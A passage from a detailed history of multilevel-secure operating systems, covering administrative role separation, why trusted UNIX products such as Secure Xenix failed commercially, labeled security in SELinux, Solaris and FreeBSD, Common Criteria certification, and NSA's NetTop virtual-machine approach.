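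Red Hat warns administrators to confirm that the new security administrator can log in before they disable the module. Otherwise, there may be nobody left who can change the policy. The procedure also depends on that person's ordinary Linux password and on a configuration file that grants the role. A site would have to prevent the system administrator from resetting the password or editing the file.

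### What the roles left undivided

Role separation applied only to commands that went through the running system. Gligor expressly excluded physical security and the vetting of staff, which were outside the scope of an Orange Book evaluation. IBM's *Secure system management* leaves the following matters to each site's own procedures:

- **Physical access.** IBM advises sites to restrict and document access to the hardware. Someone who can remove a disk and read it on another computer does not have to pass any label check, unless the disk is encrypted.
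- **Backups.** Trusted Solaris let both the system administrator and the operator make them. A full backup contains files at every label, so IBM recommends storing backups in a separate location that is as well protected as the machine.
- **Recovery and restarts.** IBM tells sites to record every restart and to check damaged files for possible security violations. This does not identify what someone did while the auditing was off.
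- **Software installation.** IBM recommends examining and testing every new program. Gligor says it was not uncommon for a site's programmers to add device drivers to the TCB and rebuild it, although any such change could invalidate the system's rating.

Karger and Schell's trap door had already shown why installation mattered, because it reached the Pentagon inside an official Honeywell release. Dividing duties among the Pentagon's administrators would not have kept it out.

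### Staffing and mistakes

The scheme also required enough staff. Merrill (1992) says in *NOT The Orange Book*, a guide to developing secure systems, that each system needs at least a part-time security person and that larger ones need full-time teams. IBM recommends two administrators "whenever possible". Assigning a different person to each of Gligor's six roles, and a second system programmer to watch the first, would take seven people, not counting cover for night shifts or holidays. Gligor let each site's management decide who would fill which roles.

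Splitting administration between two people was a heavy burden for an office with a few workstations. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Installation and Configuration* describes configuration as a two-person process by default, though a site could give both roles to one person. Nobody seems to have published a count of the sites that did so. The best evidence of merged roles is Red Hat's policy, which shows what a vendor thought customers would tolerate rather than how they actually worked.

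Published error rates for labeling and downgrading also seem to be lacking, although it is clear how errors could happen. If an administrator labels an imported Secret tape Unclassified, the system will correctly allow every user to read it. In Gligor's scheme, one security administrator can also downgrade a file without anyone else's approval. A site could therefore require two people to create a harmless account but only one to release a Secret document. Officers in the Military Message Experiment routinely pressed a confirmation key whose purpose few of them understood, which suggests that a second approval would have helped only if the second person read the document.

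### How much protection against a dishonest administrator?

The scheme gave fairly good protection against accidents and against programs that misused an administrator's authority. An operator's mistake could not change a clearance, and a flaw in the billing software did not have to endanger the labels. Its protection against dishonest administrators depended on their role:

- A **system administrator** could not grant clearances if the site had configured the roles strictly. But he might not need to if he could work at every label or take home a backup.
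- A **security administrator** could downgrade files or take over accounts. An independent auditor might catch her afterwards, but Trusted Solaris had no such role, and Red Hat's merged policy gave the auditor's powers to the system administrator.
- A **system programmer** could disable any control in the software, so the only safeguards were a second programmer and the site's own procedures.

Role separation was never meant to keep secrets from administrators. Gligor says administrative users needed clearance for the most sensitive data on the machine, since most of them had access at several levels. He also saw no need to search their software for covert channels, because reviewers had examined the code and the site had already screened the people who used it. An organization that worries about its own engineers, as AI developers now do, would therefore get little from role separation unless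 it controlled maintenance and backups just as strictly.

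## Why did the trusted UNIX products disappear?

The National Security Agency's *Information Systems Security Products and Services Catalogue* (1992), a guide for government buyers, lists three UNIX systems with labels that had Orange Book ratings in January 1992 and nine more at various stages of evaluation. The field was new. Whisenhunt (1989) reported in *gov't certified "secure" Unix* that the only UNIX on the evaluated list in July 1989 was a C2 system from Gould, which had no labels. Whisenhunt's employer, Addamax, was selling a kit that added B1 features to other companies' UNIX systems.

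Most of these "trusted" products were special editions of a vendor's ordinary UNIX. The table lists the main ones, with a dash where a product's later history is obscure.

| Vendor | Product | Class and stage in January 1992 | Later releases and fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | System V/MLS | B1 rating for release 1.1.2, extended to 1.2.0 | — |
| AT&T | System V Release 4.1 | Formal evaluation for B2 | — |
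| SecureWare | CMW+ | B1 rating | On sale from SCO in 1996 |
| Trusted Information Systems (TIS) | Trusted Xenix, formerly IBM's Secure Xenix | B2 rating for version 1.1 | Second B2 rating; few sales |
| Sun | SunOS CMW | Design analysis, division B | Became Trusted Solaris, which reached version 8 before an add-on replaced it |
| Hewlett-Packard | HP-UX BLS | Design analysis, division B | HP-UX CMW on sale in 1996 |
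| Digital | ULTRIX workstation 1.0 | Design analysis, division B | B1 rating for ULTRIX MLS+ 2.1; MLS+ on sale in 1996 |
| IBM | AIX workstation | Design analysis, division B | Probably lost; IBM later offered labels in Trusted AIX |
| SGI | UNIX, class not stated | Vendor assistance | Trusted IRIX/CMW |
| Harris | CX/SX | Design analysis for B1 | — |
| Amdahl | UTS/MLS | Design analysis | — |
| Addamax | Compartmented workstation | Design analysis, division B | — |

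Data General's only entry was AOS/VS, its own operating system, which had a C2 rating and was not a UNIX.

### Secure Xenix

In January 1984, IBM started work on a secure edition of Xenix, Microsoft's version of UNIX, at its Federal Systems Division in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The secure edition ran on the PC/AT, an IBM desktop computer. Vasudevan et al. (1987) called it an experimental system. Its features included access control lists, an auditor role and a "secure attention key" for the trusted path.

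Gary Luckenbaugh, the lead developer, had studied under Virgil Gligor, an IBM consultant who later wrote the NCSC's guide to administrative roles. In the mailing-list discussion *Government-Issue UNIX?*, Luckenbaugh (2025) recalls that he was the only full-time developer until IBM added two researchers that summer. He grew impatient with their analysis and wrote the mandatory access controls over a weekend.

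The project went on for another five years. Luckenbaugh says the NCSC's evaluators put IBM through dozens of rounds of "bring me a rock", an expression for a boss who rejects each rock without explaining which kind he wants. In 1989 IBM handed the system to TIS, the consulting company Steve Walker founded after leaving the Pentagon. Luckenbaugh says IBM gave up and sold it, but Lipner says IBM gave it away because it no longer wanted to market it.

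Luckenbaugh and Lipner also differ on why IBM withdrew, with Luckenbaugh blaming the evaluation and Lipner blaming limited demand. Both probably contributed. The evaluation was slow. In July 1989, Gwyn expected a B2 rating no earlier than mid-1990 (*gov't certified "secure" Unix*, 1989), and the final report has a 1991 serial number. But TIS finished the evaluation after IBM abandoned it, and IBM would have had more reason to persist if it had expected large sales.

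TIS renamed the system Trusted Xenix but never sold many copies. The company grew much more from firewalls than from Trusted Xenix, and it went public in 1996. Luckenbaugh believes that the NSA used Secure Xenix at Fort Meade in the mid-1990s, possibly in a guard or a telephone system. Smith (1998), a specialist in this kind of product, did not know in October 1998 whether Trusted Xenix still existed.

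Luckenbaugh's group also made a compartmented mode version of Xenix. Luckenbaugh says the group took the design for dividing the superuser's privileges from a MITRE prototype. IBM sold the group to the defense contractor Loral in 1994, along with the tapes of this version, the B2 system and the AIX workstation. Loral had no interest in keeping them, and Luckenbaugh thinks no copies survive.

### What "C2 by '92" changed

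In 1987 a government committee on information security ordered agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The NCSC promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". Since C2 did not require labels, an agency could satisfy the policy without buying any of the products in the table.

In *Government-Issue UNIX?*, Ts'o (2025) remembers the slogan as "B2 by '92", which would have created demand for labels. Lipner and others who worked on these systems at the time give it as "C2 by '92", and the 1987 requirement supports their version.

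The policy did spread the C2 features. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so government customers could hardly avoid buying an evaluated system. Faigin (*Musings on a Book of Orange*, 2013) credits the policy with helping to bring stronger security to Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows.

It is less clear that "C2 by '92" caused labeled systems to disappear. Vendors completed only four B1 evaluations by 1990 but 24 more by 1998. Repeat evaluations of the same products inflate the second figure, but companies clearly kept investing in labeled systems after the government had set a lower minimum. Lipner also thinks the policy was partly a response to the small number of highly rated products. He adds that NCSC leaders had probably accepted by then that strict label rules made systems hard to use, as the Military Message Experiment had found. If so, the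 policy confirmed that demand for labels was weak, although it also removed a chance to increase that demand.

### Too few buyers

The NCSC had counted on banks and other companies to buy mandatory controls. Lipner says it was evident by 1990 that commercial customers did not require these controls and would not use them. Ts'o gives the same reason for the vendors' withdrawal, saying that finer control over privileges would not have persuaded a customer to switch from Sun's Solaris to IBM's AIX.

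That left the government, which bought in small numbers. Nextgov traced about 560 copies of CMW+ to American customers in 1996. Sun's price comparison implies that a rival product cost at most $3,000 a copy, and at that price those copies would have brought SCO only about $1.7 million. Support contracts and hardware sales would have added to this, but the vendor also had to pay for evaluation and for adapting the product to each new release of its UNIX.

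Even the most optimistic forecast implied little revenue. A contractor thought the Defense Department might eventually need 10,000 workstations, which at Sun's price of $995 would have brought the whole industry about $10 million in license fees, less than half the cost of the LOCK program alone. A B1 workstation cost far less to develop than LOCK, but at least nine companies were working on labeled UNIX systems in 1992 and would have had to share those fees. Cryptosmith also attributes the absence of multilevel security from commercial products to high development costs and a small number of users.

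These companies often duplicated each other's work. Luckenbaugh met the developers of KSOS, an earlier government-funded secure UNIX, only after Loral had bought both his employer and theirs. He learned of AT&T's system decades after it and his own had been in evaluation at the same time.

### The cost of a separate edition

UNIX vendors usually kept a separate trusted edition, which needed its own tests, manuals and evaluation. Customers who chose it risked getting older software. Honeywell, by contrast, had put labels into every copy of Multics, so customers who used them also got each improvement to the product.

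Trusted Xenix lagged behind the hardware market. In January 1992, when many companies were making cheap copies of IBM's PC, TIS still had a version for such machines in design analysis. A commenter on Faigin's post who took part in the early evaluations says that evaluated products were typically years behind the market and that most were approved only in configurations too limited for real use.

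Vendors surely lost some sales because of the evaluation lag, but government buyers did not always insist on an evaluated version. The Air Force's workstation program included Trusted Solaris before it had an American rating. The ability to run ordinary applications may have mattered more, and SCO said it had won its largest customer this way. Many programs needed changes to work under labels, and their publishers had little reason to do that work for a few hundred customers.

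A common standard could have reduced the cost by letting programmers write for all the trusted UNIX systems at once. AT&T proposed one in 1986, when Gould was the only company with a product in use. About a year later, two participants had the work moved to the committee for POSIX, the standard interface for UNIX, because they suspected AT&T of trying to push its own plans through. Casey Schaufler of SGI, who described the early work in a 1999 exchange with a Linux developer named Ted (*Re: inheritable set*), says their suspicion was correct.

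The committee worked on the draft for ten years, with as many as fifty people contributing at a time (Schaufler (1999), in *POSIX ACLs*). The draft combined five subjects that Schaufler later thought should have been separate: access control lists, auditing, the division of superuser powers, information labels and mandatory access control. The source text once disappeared for a year, and the committee recovered only part of it.

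Schaufler, the draft's last technical editor, had to request its withdrawal after the seventeenth version. In a reply to Peter (2002), in *Posix.1e?*, he explained that by the end only SGI and IBM cared enough to continue, and that IBM would not pay for travel. He also says that around 1995 computer companies in general had stopped treating standards as important.

The lack of an official standard explains little of the market's failure. Schaufler says most vendors built their systems to follow the draft standard anyway, with AT&T and Hewlett-Packard the main exceptions. The draft failed mainly because the companies paying for the work lost interest.

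### Export rules and cheap PCs

Export restrictions mattered most for the highest classes. Smith lists rising costs, evaluation requirements and expected export trouble among the reasons Digital cancelled its A1 project. But vendors aimed most of the trusted UNIX products at the lower B1 class, and Sun had Trusted Solaris evaluated in Europe. Export rules are therefore a poor explanation for the decline of the UNIX products as a group.

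Cheap computers weakened one of the original arguments for multilevel systems. The Air Force had wanted Secret and Top Secret users to share Multics because a second mainframe was expensive. By the 1990s an agency could give an analyst a second PC for a small fraction of that cost, and ordinary PCs ran current applications. Two machines took up more desk space and made it awkward to move data between levels, so agencies still had a reason to buy compartmented workstations. But the hardware savings could no longer pay for much special software.

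### Was the technology or the purchasing at fault?

Lipner says the Orange Book diverted researchers and vendors into "blind alleys," including mandatory security, formal models and excessive documentation. He had seen the problem as a manager at Digital, where he cancelled the VAX kernel. In his view the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products, and neither commercial nor government customers valued the changes the Orange Book required.

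David Bell and Roger Schell judge the technology more favorably. In *Looking Back at the Bell-La Padula Model* (2005), Bell wrote that the model and the engineering work around it had identified principles that still held. Schell points to systems built on security kernels that ran for years without a reported security patch. Both had a stake, since Bell had helped create the model and worked on Trusted Xenix at TIS, and Schell was selling GEMSOS.

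If the technology worked, the products may have disappeared because too few customers bought them, and vendors did have reason to complain about government purchasing. The Defense Department spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research between about 1980 and 2005, but it never guaranteed a market for the results. The procurement officer who rejected a B2 requirement as anticompetitive penalized Honeywell for being the only company to have met it. The Defense Intelligence Agency started the compartmented workstation program but had stopped supporting it by 1996.

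Buyers who accepted unrated products mainly reduced the value of a rating. When the Air Force accepted Trusted Solaris without a rating, it still got labels and Sun still made the sale. Such exceptions hurt companies that had paid for an evaluation, but they do not explain why so few customers wanted labels. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agencies waived the rating requirement.

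Lipner and Schell are also partly answering different questions, because a control can work well and still be a bad investment for the company that sells it. Lipner himself mentions informal reports that mandatory controls were useful at the Pentagon's Multics site, but there were too few such sites to support a dozen vendors.

Small demand best explains the sales and cancellations. Purchasing policy reduced demand further, and vendors could not sell enough to cover the cost of evaluation and of a separate edition. Trusted Xenix comes closest to a test of whether removing some of these obstacles would have been enough. It had a B2 rating, ran on a desktop computer instead of an expensive minicomputer, and was sold by a company whose head had designed the government's strategy for buying secure products. It still sold poorly, although its narrow range of hardware and applications may have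 been part of the reason.

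## What did Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD take over, and what did their certificates cover?

Labels outlasted the trusted UNIX products as optional parts of ordinary operating systems. Linux, Solaris and FreeBSD added mandatory access control to their standard kernels, so vendors no longer needed a separate edition for customers who wanted it.

### From Mach to Linux

The Linux version began with a series of research systems for the NSA. The first, DTMach, extended Carnegie Mellon University's Mach *microkernel*. A microkernel is a small kernel that leaves files and most other services to separate server programs. Jaeger (2008), in *Operating System Security*, explains that DTMach combined Bell-LaPadula labels with type enforcement, which Secure Computing had developed for LOCK. The labels protected secrecy, while the type rules protected integrity, for example by letting only administrators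 install code and only authorized downgraders relabel certain data.

Work on its successor, DTOS, ran from October 1993 to June 1997. According to Secure Computing Corporation's *DTOS Lessons Learned Report* (1997), DTOS belonged to a research program called Synergy, which aimed in the long term to get vendors to put strong security into their commercial systems. DTOS therefore had to run existing Mach programs unchanged wherever the policy allowed, at about Mach's speed. It also had to support other policies besides military labels.

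DTOS did this by separating decisions from enforcement:

1. A process asks for an operation, such as mapping a file into memory.
2. The microkernel asks a *security server* whether the policy permits it.
3. The security server looks up the labels of the process and the object, and answers.
4. The microkernel carries out the operation or refuses it.

Developers could change the policy by changing only the security server. Making the microkernel's permission checks precise enough was harder. In Mach, a process with the right to send messages to a server could send it any message, so a program that needed to map a file could also send the memory server every other kind of request. DTOS gave the microkernel a longer list of distinct operations, so a policy could permit only the mapping request.

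Mach was slow, so the project moved to Fluke, a faster microkernel from the University of Utah. The resulting design, Flask, kept the security server. Jaeger writes that the developers then shifted their attention from multilevel security to type enforcement, because type enforcement was more general and they now cared more about integrity. Fluke attracted few users, so the NSA moved the design to Linux and released it as Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux) in December 2000. SELinux entered the standard Linux kernel in 2003.

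### Reading an SELinux context

SELinux attaches a *security context* to every process and file. A process of an analyst cleared to Top Secret, who is now working at Secret, might have this one:

`staff_u:staff_r:staff_t:s2:c0-s3:c0,c1`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `staff_u` | SELinux user, which limits the roles and levels available to the person |
| `staff_r` | Role, which limits the types her processes may have |
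| `staff_t` | Type, which the type enforcement rules refer to |
| `s2:c0` | Current label: level 2 with category 0, here (Secret, {CRYPTO}) |
| `s3:c0,c1` | Clearance: level 3 with categories 0 and 1, here (Top Secret, {CRYPTO, NUCLEAR}) |

The usual multilevel policy provides 16 levels and 1,024 categories. The site decides what their numbers mean, as with the domains of interpretation in CIPSO.

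When the process opens a file, Linux first checks the ordinary permissions. SELinux then looks for a type rule that allows processes of type `staff_t` to read files of that type, and refuses if it finds none. Finally, it applies the constraints on levels. The constraint on reading files, slightly shortened from the policy that most distributions build on, is:

```
mlsconstrain file { read getattr execute }
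  (( l1 dom l2 ) or
   (( t1 == mlsfilereadtoclr ) and ( h1 dom l2 )) or
   ( t1 == mlsfileread ) or
   ( t2 == mlstrustedobject ));
```

Here `l1` is the process's current label, `h1` is its clearance and `l2` is the file's label. The types of the process and the file are `t1` and `t2`. The second line requires the process's label to dominate the file's, and the other lines are exemptions. A process whose type is marked `mlsfilereadtoclr` may read anything up to its clearance, and one whose type is marked `mlsfileread` may read everything. The last line exempts files that every process needs.

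If `staff_t` has none of these marks, the analyst's process cannot open a file labeled `s3:c0,c1`, even though her clearance covers it. She has to start a new session at the higher level. The write constraint is stricter than the star property because it requires the process and the file to have equal labels, as Multics did. It also has its own exemptions.

SELinux thus expresses trusted subjects as types. An auditor can list every exempt type by searching the policy, and the type rules can restrict which program files may run with an exempt type and what else those programs may access. This is tidier than the privilege bits of earlier systems, but it doesn't shrink the trusted computing base. The whole Linux kernel runs with full hardware privilege, so an attacker who exploits a flaw anywhere in it can switch SELinux off.

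Most installations never use the levels. Red Hat's default policy, called *targeted*, applies type enforcement mainly to network services and other system programs and leaves ordinary users almost unrestricted. Every label in it has level `s0`. The system uses categories to isolate virtual machines and containers, not to classify information. Each virtual machine or container gets its own pair of category numbers, so if it breaks out of its confinement, it still can't open another's files. Red Hat maintains the multilevel policy as a separate package and advises against using it on machines that run the X Window System. Nobody seems to have published a count of the sites that install it.

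### Solaris: one zone for each label

Sun began merging Trusted Solaris into its standard system in 2001 and finished in 2006, with the third update of Solaris 10. The label-checking code then shipped in every Solaris kernel. If a customer didn't turn on the added layer, Trusted Extensions, all labels on the system were equal, as at a Multics site that kept everything at SYSTEM_LOW.

Glenn Faden and Christoph Schuba of Sun describe the design of Solaris Trusted Extensions in a chapter of Jaeger's book. Solaris could already divide a machine into *zones*, which look like separate computers to the programs inside them but share one kernel. Trusted Extensions gave each zone a unique label. Every process in a zone has the zone's label, and every file has the label of the file system that contains it. Sun therefore did not have to store a label with each file or change its file system formats.

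The chapter shows what a program sees in a zone labeled CONFIDENTIAL : NEED TO KNOW, which dominates two other zones. Some of the directories are:

| Directory | Access | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/jdoe` and `/tmp` | Read and write | CONFIDENTIAL : NEED TO KNOW |
| `/zone/internal/export/home/jdoe` | Read only | CONFIDENTIAL : INTERNAL USE ONLY |
| `/zone/public/export/home/jdoe` | Read only | PUBLIC |
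| `/usr` and `/lib` | Read only | ADMIN_LOW, the lowest label |

This design avoids most of the earlier failures in ordinary applications because each zone has its own `/tmp`, home directories and network services. An editor running in the higher zone, for example, saves its settings in that zone's copy of the home directory. Faden and Schuba say that applications need no modification. They worked for the vendor, but the claim is plausible for programs that stay within one label, since these will not have files they can read but unexpectedly cannot change.

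No process in a labeled zone can obtain a privilege to write to a lower-level file. Files in higher zones are invisible, so a program can't write to them either. A site that needs to send data upward can set up a one-way pipe, for example to collect logs where the lower zone can't alter them. Administrators can choose whether a zone can read lower-level files. Faden and Schuba warn that a user in a higher zone might run a program from a lower one and let it handle more sensitive data. To prevent this, an administrator can forbid running programs from the lower-level directories or leave those directories out of the zone.

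Users who work at the same label share a zone, and only ordinary permissions separate them. All the zones depend on a single kernel, so a flaw in it can expose every label at once. Faden and Schuba say that sharing a kernel does not slow the system, because Solaris does not have to emulate hardware. They acknowledge that reused code limits how far anyone can verify the system. Oracle still provides Trusted Extensions with Solaris 11.

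### FreeBSD's modules

The TrustedBSD project used a design closer to Flask's. It added a framework to the FreeBSD kernel that calls policy modules at each access, much as the Linux kernel calls SELinux. Jaeger mentions SEBSD, a port of SELinux. FreeBSD also has two modules, `mac_mls` for Bell-LaPadula labels and `mac_biba` for Biba's integrity rules, which STOP also enforces. An administrator can load either or both.

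A label such as `mls/10:2+3` means level 10 with categories 2 and 3. All files on a disk volume share one label unless the administrator enables labels for individual files. Both modules still come with FreeBSD, but its manual warns against relying on the framework alone to contain a malicious superuser, because the checks do not cover every route an attacker might take. Both modules have far fewer users than SELinux. The framework was more successful than the modules, since Apple adopted it as the basis for confining applications on its own systems.

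### What the labeled profile required

Government buyers wanted these systems certified, and for labels that meant certification against the Labeled Security Protection Profile (LSPP). A *protection profile* lists the requirements for one kind of product. The NSA wrote the LSPP in 1999 to carry class B1 over into the Common Criteria. Like B1, it required labels with mandatory rules, discretionary permissions and an audit trail, but not a search for covert channels.

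The profile required only modest evidence. Common Criteria's *Archived Protection Profiles* lists it at EAL3, though vendors usually had their products evaluated at EAL4. Route Fifty's *Red Hat, Sun aim for security certification* (2005) reported on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 and Solaris 10 while both were being evaluated at EAL4. The vendors were planning desktop systems that would work across many classifications, so that analysts would no longer need a separate computer for each.

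The results came over the next three years. The two companion profiles in the table were the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), which carried over the requirements of class C2, and the Role-Based Access Control Protection Profile (RBACPP), which covered administrative roles.

| System | Certificate | Level | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris 10 | 2006 | EAL4+ | CAPP |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5 | 2007 | EAL4+ | LSPP, CAPP, RBACPP |
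| Solaris 10 with Trusted Extensions | June 2008 | EAL4+ | LSPP, CAPP, RBACPP |

The years for Solaris 10 and Red Hat come from Heiser (2019), *Formal Verification and seL4*, lecture slides by a leader of the seL4 project. He noted that Sun had paid for an EAL4+ evaluation against a profile written for EAL3. A buyer could learn little from the level alone, because Solaris 10's first certificate had the same EAL4+ level as the other two but required no labels. Trusted Solaris 8 had been evaluated against all three profiles in 2000.

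### The certified configuration

A certificate covered one configuration on named hardware. Red Hat 5 was evaluated separately on IBM and Hewlett-Packard servers, and Trusted Extensions ran on both Sun's SPARC processors and x86 machines.

To set up the certified form of Red Hat, the administrator installed a prescribed set of packages with a script and used the multilevel policy instead of the targeted policy of a normal installation. The certified system had no graphical desktop, because nobody had yet finished connecting SELinux's labels to the X server. The Linux certificate therefore covered a labeled server but not the multilevel desktop for analysts that the vendors had been planning in 2005. Solaris Trusted Extensions did include a labeled desktop.

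Any security update made the system differ from the certified one, as it had under the Orange Book. According to a post on GovLoop, a site for government employees, the buyer and others had to agree on whether the differences between the evaluated configuration and the one for sale were acceptable. A customer running the default policy had not installed any of the label controls described in the certificate.

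### What EAL4 said about attackers

At EAL4 the evaluators looked for vulnerabilities and tried to exploit them. Under the rules then in force, the product had to resist attackers with a low attack potential, a score that combined time, skill, equipment and knowledge of the product. The plus sign in these certificates usually meant that the vendor had a procedure for handling reported flaws, not that the product offered stronger protection.

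The profile was more explicit about this than the marketing. It described its protection as suitable for a well-managed group of non-hostile users who might breach security by accident or in a casual attempt. Karger and Schell had been willing to let the Pentagon run Multics in roughly the same benign environment. A labeled system that met the profile might well have stopped a Trojan horse from copying a Secret file to a lower level, but its certificate gave no evidence that it could withstand a foreign intelligence service, the kind of attacker that had led the military to want labels.

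Heiser wrote more bluntly, next to his list of systems certified at EAL3 and EAL4, that they "get regularly hacked". He also says in his table that evaluation at EAL4 ignores the implementation, which is slightly unfair because the evaluators did examine a sample of the source code. He has an interest in the comparison, since he helped build a kernel with proofs down to the machine code. But his main point holds, because a sample cannot reveal much about millions of lines of code that all run with full privilege.

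Others had made the same complaint on grounds of cost. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro of Johns Hopkins, who had led the work on the EROS window system, called evaluation no worse than other kinds of inspection but "not cost-effective". Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, also said the effort was not worth the money.

### How the American scheme dropped labels

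The American scheme archived the LSPP in September 2007, the year of Red Hat's certificate. Trusted Extensions received its own certificate nine months later, while the profile was still current in Britain, where it lasted until 2013. Common Criteria's archive shows what happened to the American requirements for operating systems afterwards:

| American profile | Issued | Archived | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
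| Labeled Security, 1.b | October 1999 | September 2007 | EAL3 |
| Multilevel operating systems, 1.91 | March 2007 | October 2009 | "Medium" robustness |
| Separation kernels, 1.03 | June 2007 | September 2011 | EAL6 |
| General-purpose systems on a network, 1.0 | August 2010 | January 2013 | EAL2+ |
| General-purpose systems, 3.9 | January 2013 | July 2015 | None claimed |
| General-purpose systems, 4.2.1 | April 2019 | March 2023 | EAL1 |

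The multilevel profile, which was meant to demand more than the LSPP, lasted only two and a half years. *Separation kernels*, small kernels that only divide a machine into isolated compartments, had the highest requirements in the table. According to Heiser, an attempt to evaluate one on ordinary PC hardware led the NSA to conclude in March 2010 that the hardware was too complex. The NSA then stopped certifying anything at EAL5 or above.

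The American and German schemes worked together on version 3.9 of the protection profile for general-purpose operating systems. *Operating System Protection Profile and Community* (Intemann, 2013) lists IBM and Microsoft among the contributors. Under the draft guide for evaluators, NIAP and BSI's *General-Purpose Operating System Protection Profile*, evaluators would work from the vendor's existing manuals, because the two schemes wanted to discourage documents written only for the evaluation. The vendor would choose the interfaces that implemented each security feature, and the evaluators would test those. Nobody would have to show that the list was complete, because, according to the guide, such an argument would be "very difficult to make for a modern operating system".

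This was a sensible response to the wasted paperwork of the 1980s, but it also gave up the second requirement of the reference monitor, that every access go through it. In the draft's example, a customer who needed to log in with a certificate would have to test that feature if the evaluators had tested only password login. Evaluators could still search for undocumented interfaces when they looked for vulnerabilities.

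In 2014, the American scheme moved operating systems to short feature lists and issued new rules on which products it would accept. The countries in the Common Criteria agreement also lowered the highest level at which they recognize one another's general certificates from EAL4 to EAL2. NIAP's *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2015) was the first American operating system profile after these changes, and describes itself as a "significant revision". Later versions, through 5.0 (2025), have kept the same form.

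Germany kept certifying labeled security for longer. BSI's *Operating System Protection Profile* (2010) had a basic part and optional packages, including one for labeled security. In 2012, Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 received an EAL4+ certificate that included this package.

### What buyers of labeled Linux rely on now

A Linux vendor today gets a certificate against the general profile. Oracle, for example, advertises that Oracle Linux 9 meets version 4.3 and appears on the American list of approved products, which government buyers consult. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems Version 4.3* lists network attacks, eavesdropping, local attacks and limited physical access as the threats this version considers. The profile's assurance level is EAL1, the lowest. As with BAE's STOP, a product can pass without anyone testing its labels.

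The American scheme tightened its acceptance rules in February 2025. According to *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the evaluation laboratory atsec, a profile must now cover a product's core functionality, meaning the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. A system marketed mainly for its labels would therefore seem to fit the general profile badly. Red Hat and Oracle avoid this problem because they sell general-purpose systems that include labels as one feature.

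Agencies also use standard settings. ATO Pathways' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* reproduces a draft list of 210 configuration rules based on version 4.2.1 of the profile and describes it as suitable for national security systems. Such a list helps a site reproduce the tested configuration, but its requirements for labels can be no stricter than the profile's.

For evidence that the labels work, a buyer relies on the vendor's continued maintenance of the multilevel policy, the open source code, and whatever testing the agency does before it approves a system for use. Outsiders have examined the code far more than they did SCOMP or GEMSOS. But most people who use or study it work with the targeted policy, so a mistake in the rules for access between levels could go unnoticed for years.

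## Why did agencies turn to separate machines and virtual machines?

Labels let one operating system hold data at several classifications. An agency could avoid using labels by giving each classification its own physical or virtual machine running ordinary software. In *NetTop Eight Years Later*, NSA researchers Meushaw and Simard call this arrangement *multiple single levels* (MSL). They say they coined the term because people confused the arrangement with multilevel security (MLS).

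### One report from two sources

Suppose an analyst has to write one assessment using a Secret report on a ship's route and a Top Secret intercept of its radio traffic.

| Task | MLS | MSL |
|---|---|---|
| Open the sources | Reads both in one Top Secret session | Opens each on a different machine |
| Combine them | Copies from both into a Top Secret document | Retypes the Secret text, or sends the file up through a one-way link or a guard |
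| Check for changes to the Secret report | Opens the file again | Looks on the Secret machine and transfers any changes |
| Issue a Secret version | Uses a trusted program to downgrade the text | Sends the text down through a guard |

If the isolation holds, MSL stops a Trojan horse as effectively as the star property does, because hidden code on the Top Secret machine has no Secret disk or network to write to. Ordinary programs also keep working, because each machine has its own scratch files and mailboxes at a single level.

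With separate machines or virtual machines, an analyst working at a higher level can no longer read lower-level files directly. She can't keep one set of files for both levels or run one search over everything. Solaris Trusted Extensions was a compromise, since its zones could read files in lower zones, but its applications had to run on Solaris. Most analysts wanted Windows, which an MSL machine could run.

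### From several PCs to thin clients

In the simplest form of MSL, an analyst had a separate PC for each network. John Woodruff of the Air Force Research Laboratory often found analysts with six to eight computers on one desk, according to Route Fifty's *Groundbreaking SecureView empowers intell analysts, protects data* (2013). A switch that connected one keyboard, screen and mouse to all of them reduced the clutter but not the number of computers. According to AIS's product sheet *SecureView* (2020), three PCs use over 1,300 watts, while one machine that replaces them uses 450.

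The Defense Intelligence Agency's Trusted Workstation program replaced analysts' desktop computers with *thin clients*, terminals that display sessions running on a server. Each server ran Trusted Solaris and had physical connections to networks at different security levels. Chen (2006) reported in *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* that the program had 10,000 users in May 2006 and planned to add 8,000 by late 2008. Some analysts had previously needed access to as many as 11 networks.

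That was slower than the program had hoped. Network Computing had earlier reported a goal of moving 80 percent of 25,000 to 30,000 desktops, or at least 20,000, by the end of fiscal 2007. Still, Trusted Solaris reached far more people this way than the few hundred users Nextgov had found for most labeled workstations. Its labels kept the sessions apart, while the analysts mostly worked in Windows.

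### NetTop

NetTop put the separate computers back on the desk as virtual machines. In 1999 the NSA's advisory board warned that the government's most sensitive systems had come to depend on commercial software with inadequate security. It gave the agency's researchers a year to find a solution, and they demonstrated a prototype in July 2000:

- SELinux ran on the hardware, with no user accounts and no application except VMware, a commercial virtual machine monitor.
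- VMware ran a virtual machine for each classification, usually with Windows in it.
- Encryption software and routers ran in virtual machines of their own, so an attacker who took over Windows could not switch off the encryption.

Digital's VAX security kernel had used virtual machines similarly, but its developers had designed it for class A1, while NetTop relied on two large general-purpose products.

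Seven NSA analysts spent ten weeks trying to break out of a virtual machine. They could crash the one they were using, but not the host or the other virtual machines. In 2001, fifteen trainee network specialists attacked a two-network version of NetTop for twelve weeks. They found the SELinux policy so restrictive that they asked the developers to loosen it to give them a starting point. They found no decisive flaw but would endorse NetTop only for adjacent levels, such as Secret and Top Secret. Their caution was reasonable, because a few months of failed attacks are much weaker evidence of security than a verified design.

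After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the military's Central Command needed access to many coalition networks and had little space for more computers. The NSA built a version of NetTop for the command that connected to six networks. Users liked it, but support staff were less enthusiastic, partly because the NSA did not at first provide round-the-clock help. When Windows crashed in one virtual machine, an experienced operator pressed the computer's reset button, which restarted all the virtual machines.

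The NSA took more than 18 months to approve NetTop for classified use, and approved it only for separating Secret from Top Secret. NetTop's designers intended it for sites where every user was cleared for the most highly classified network connected to it.

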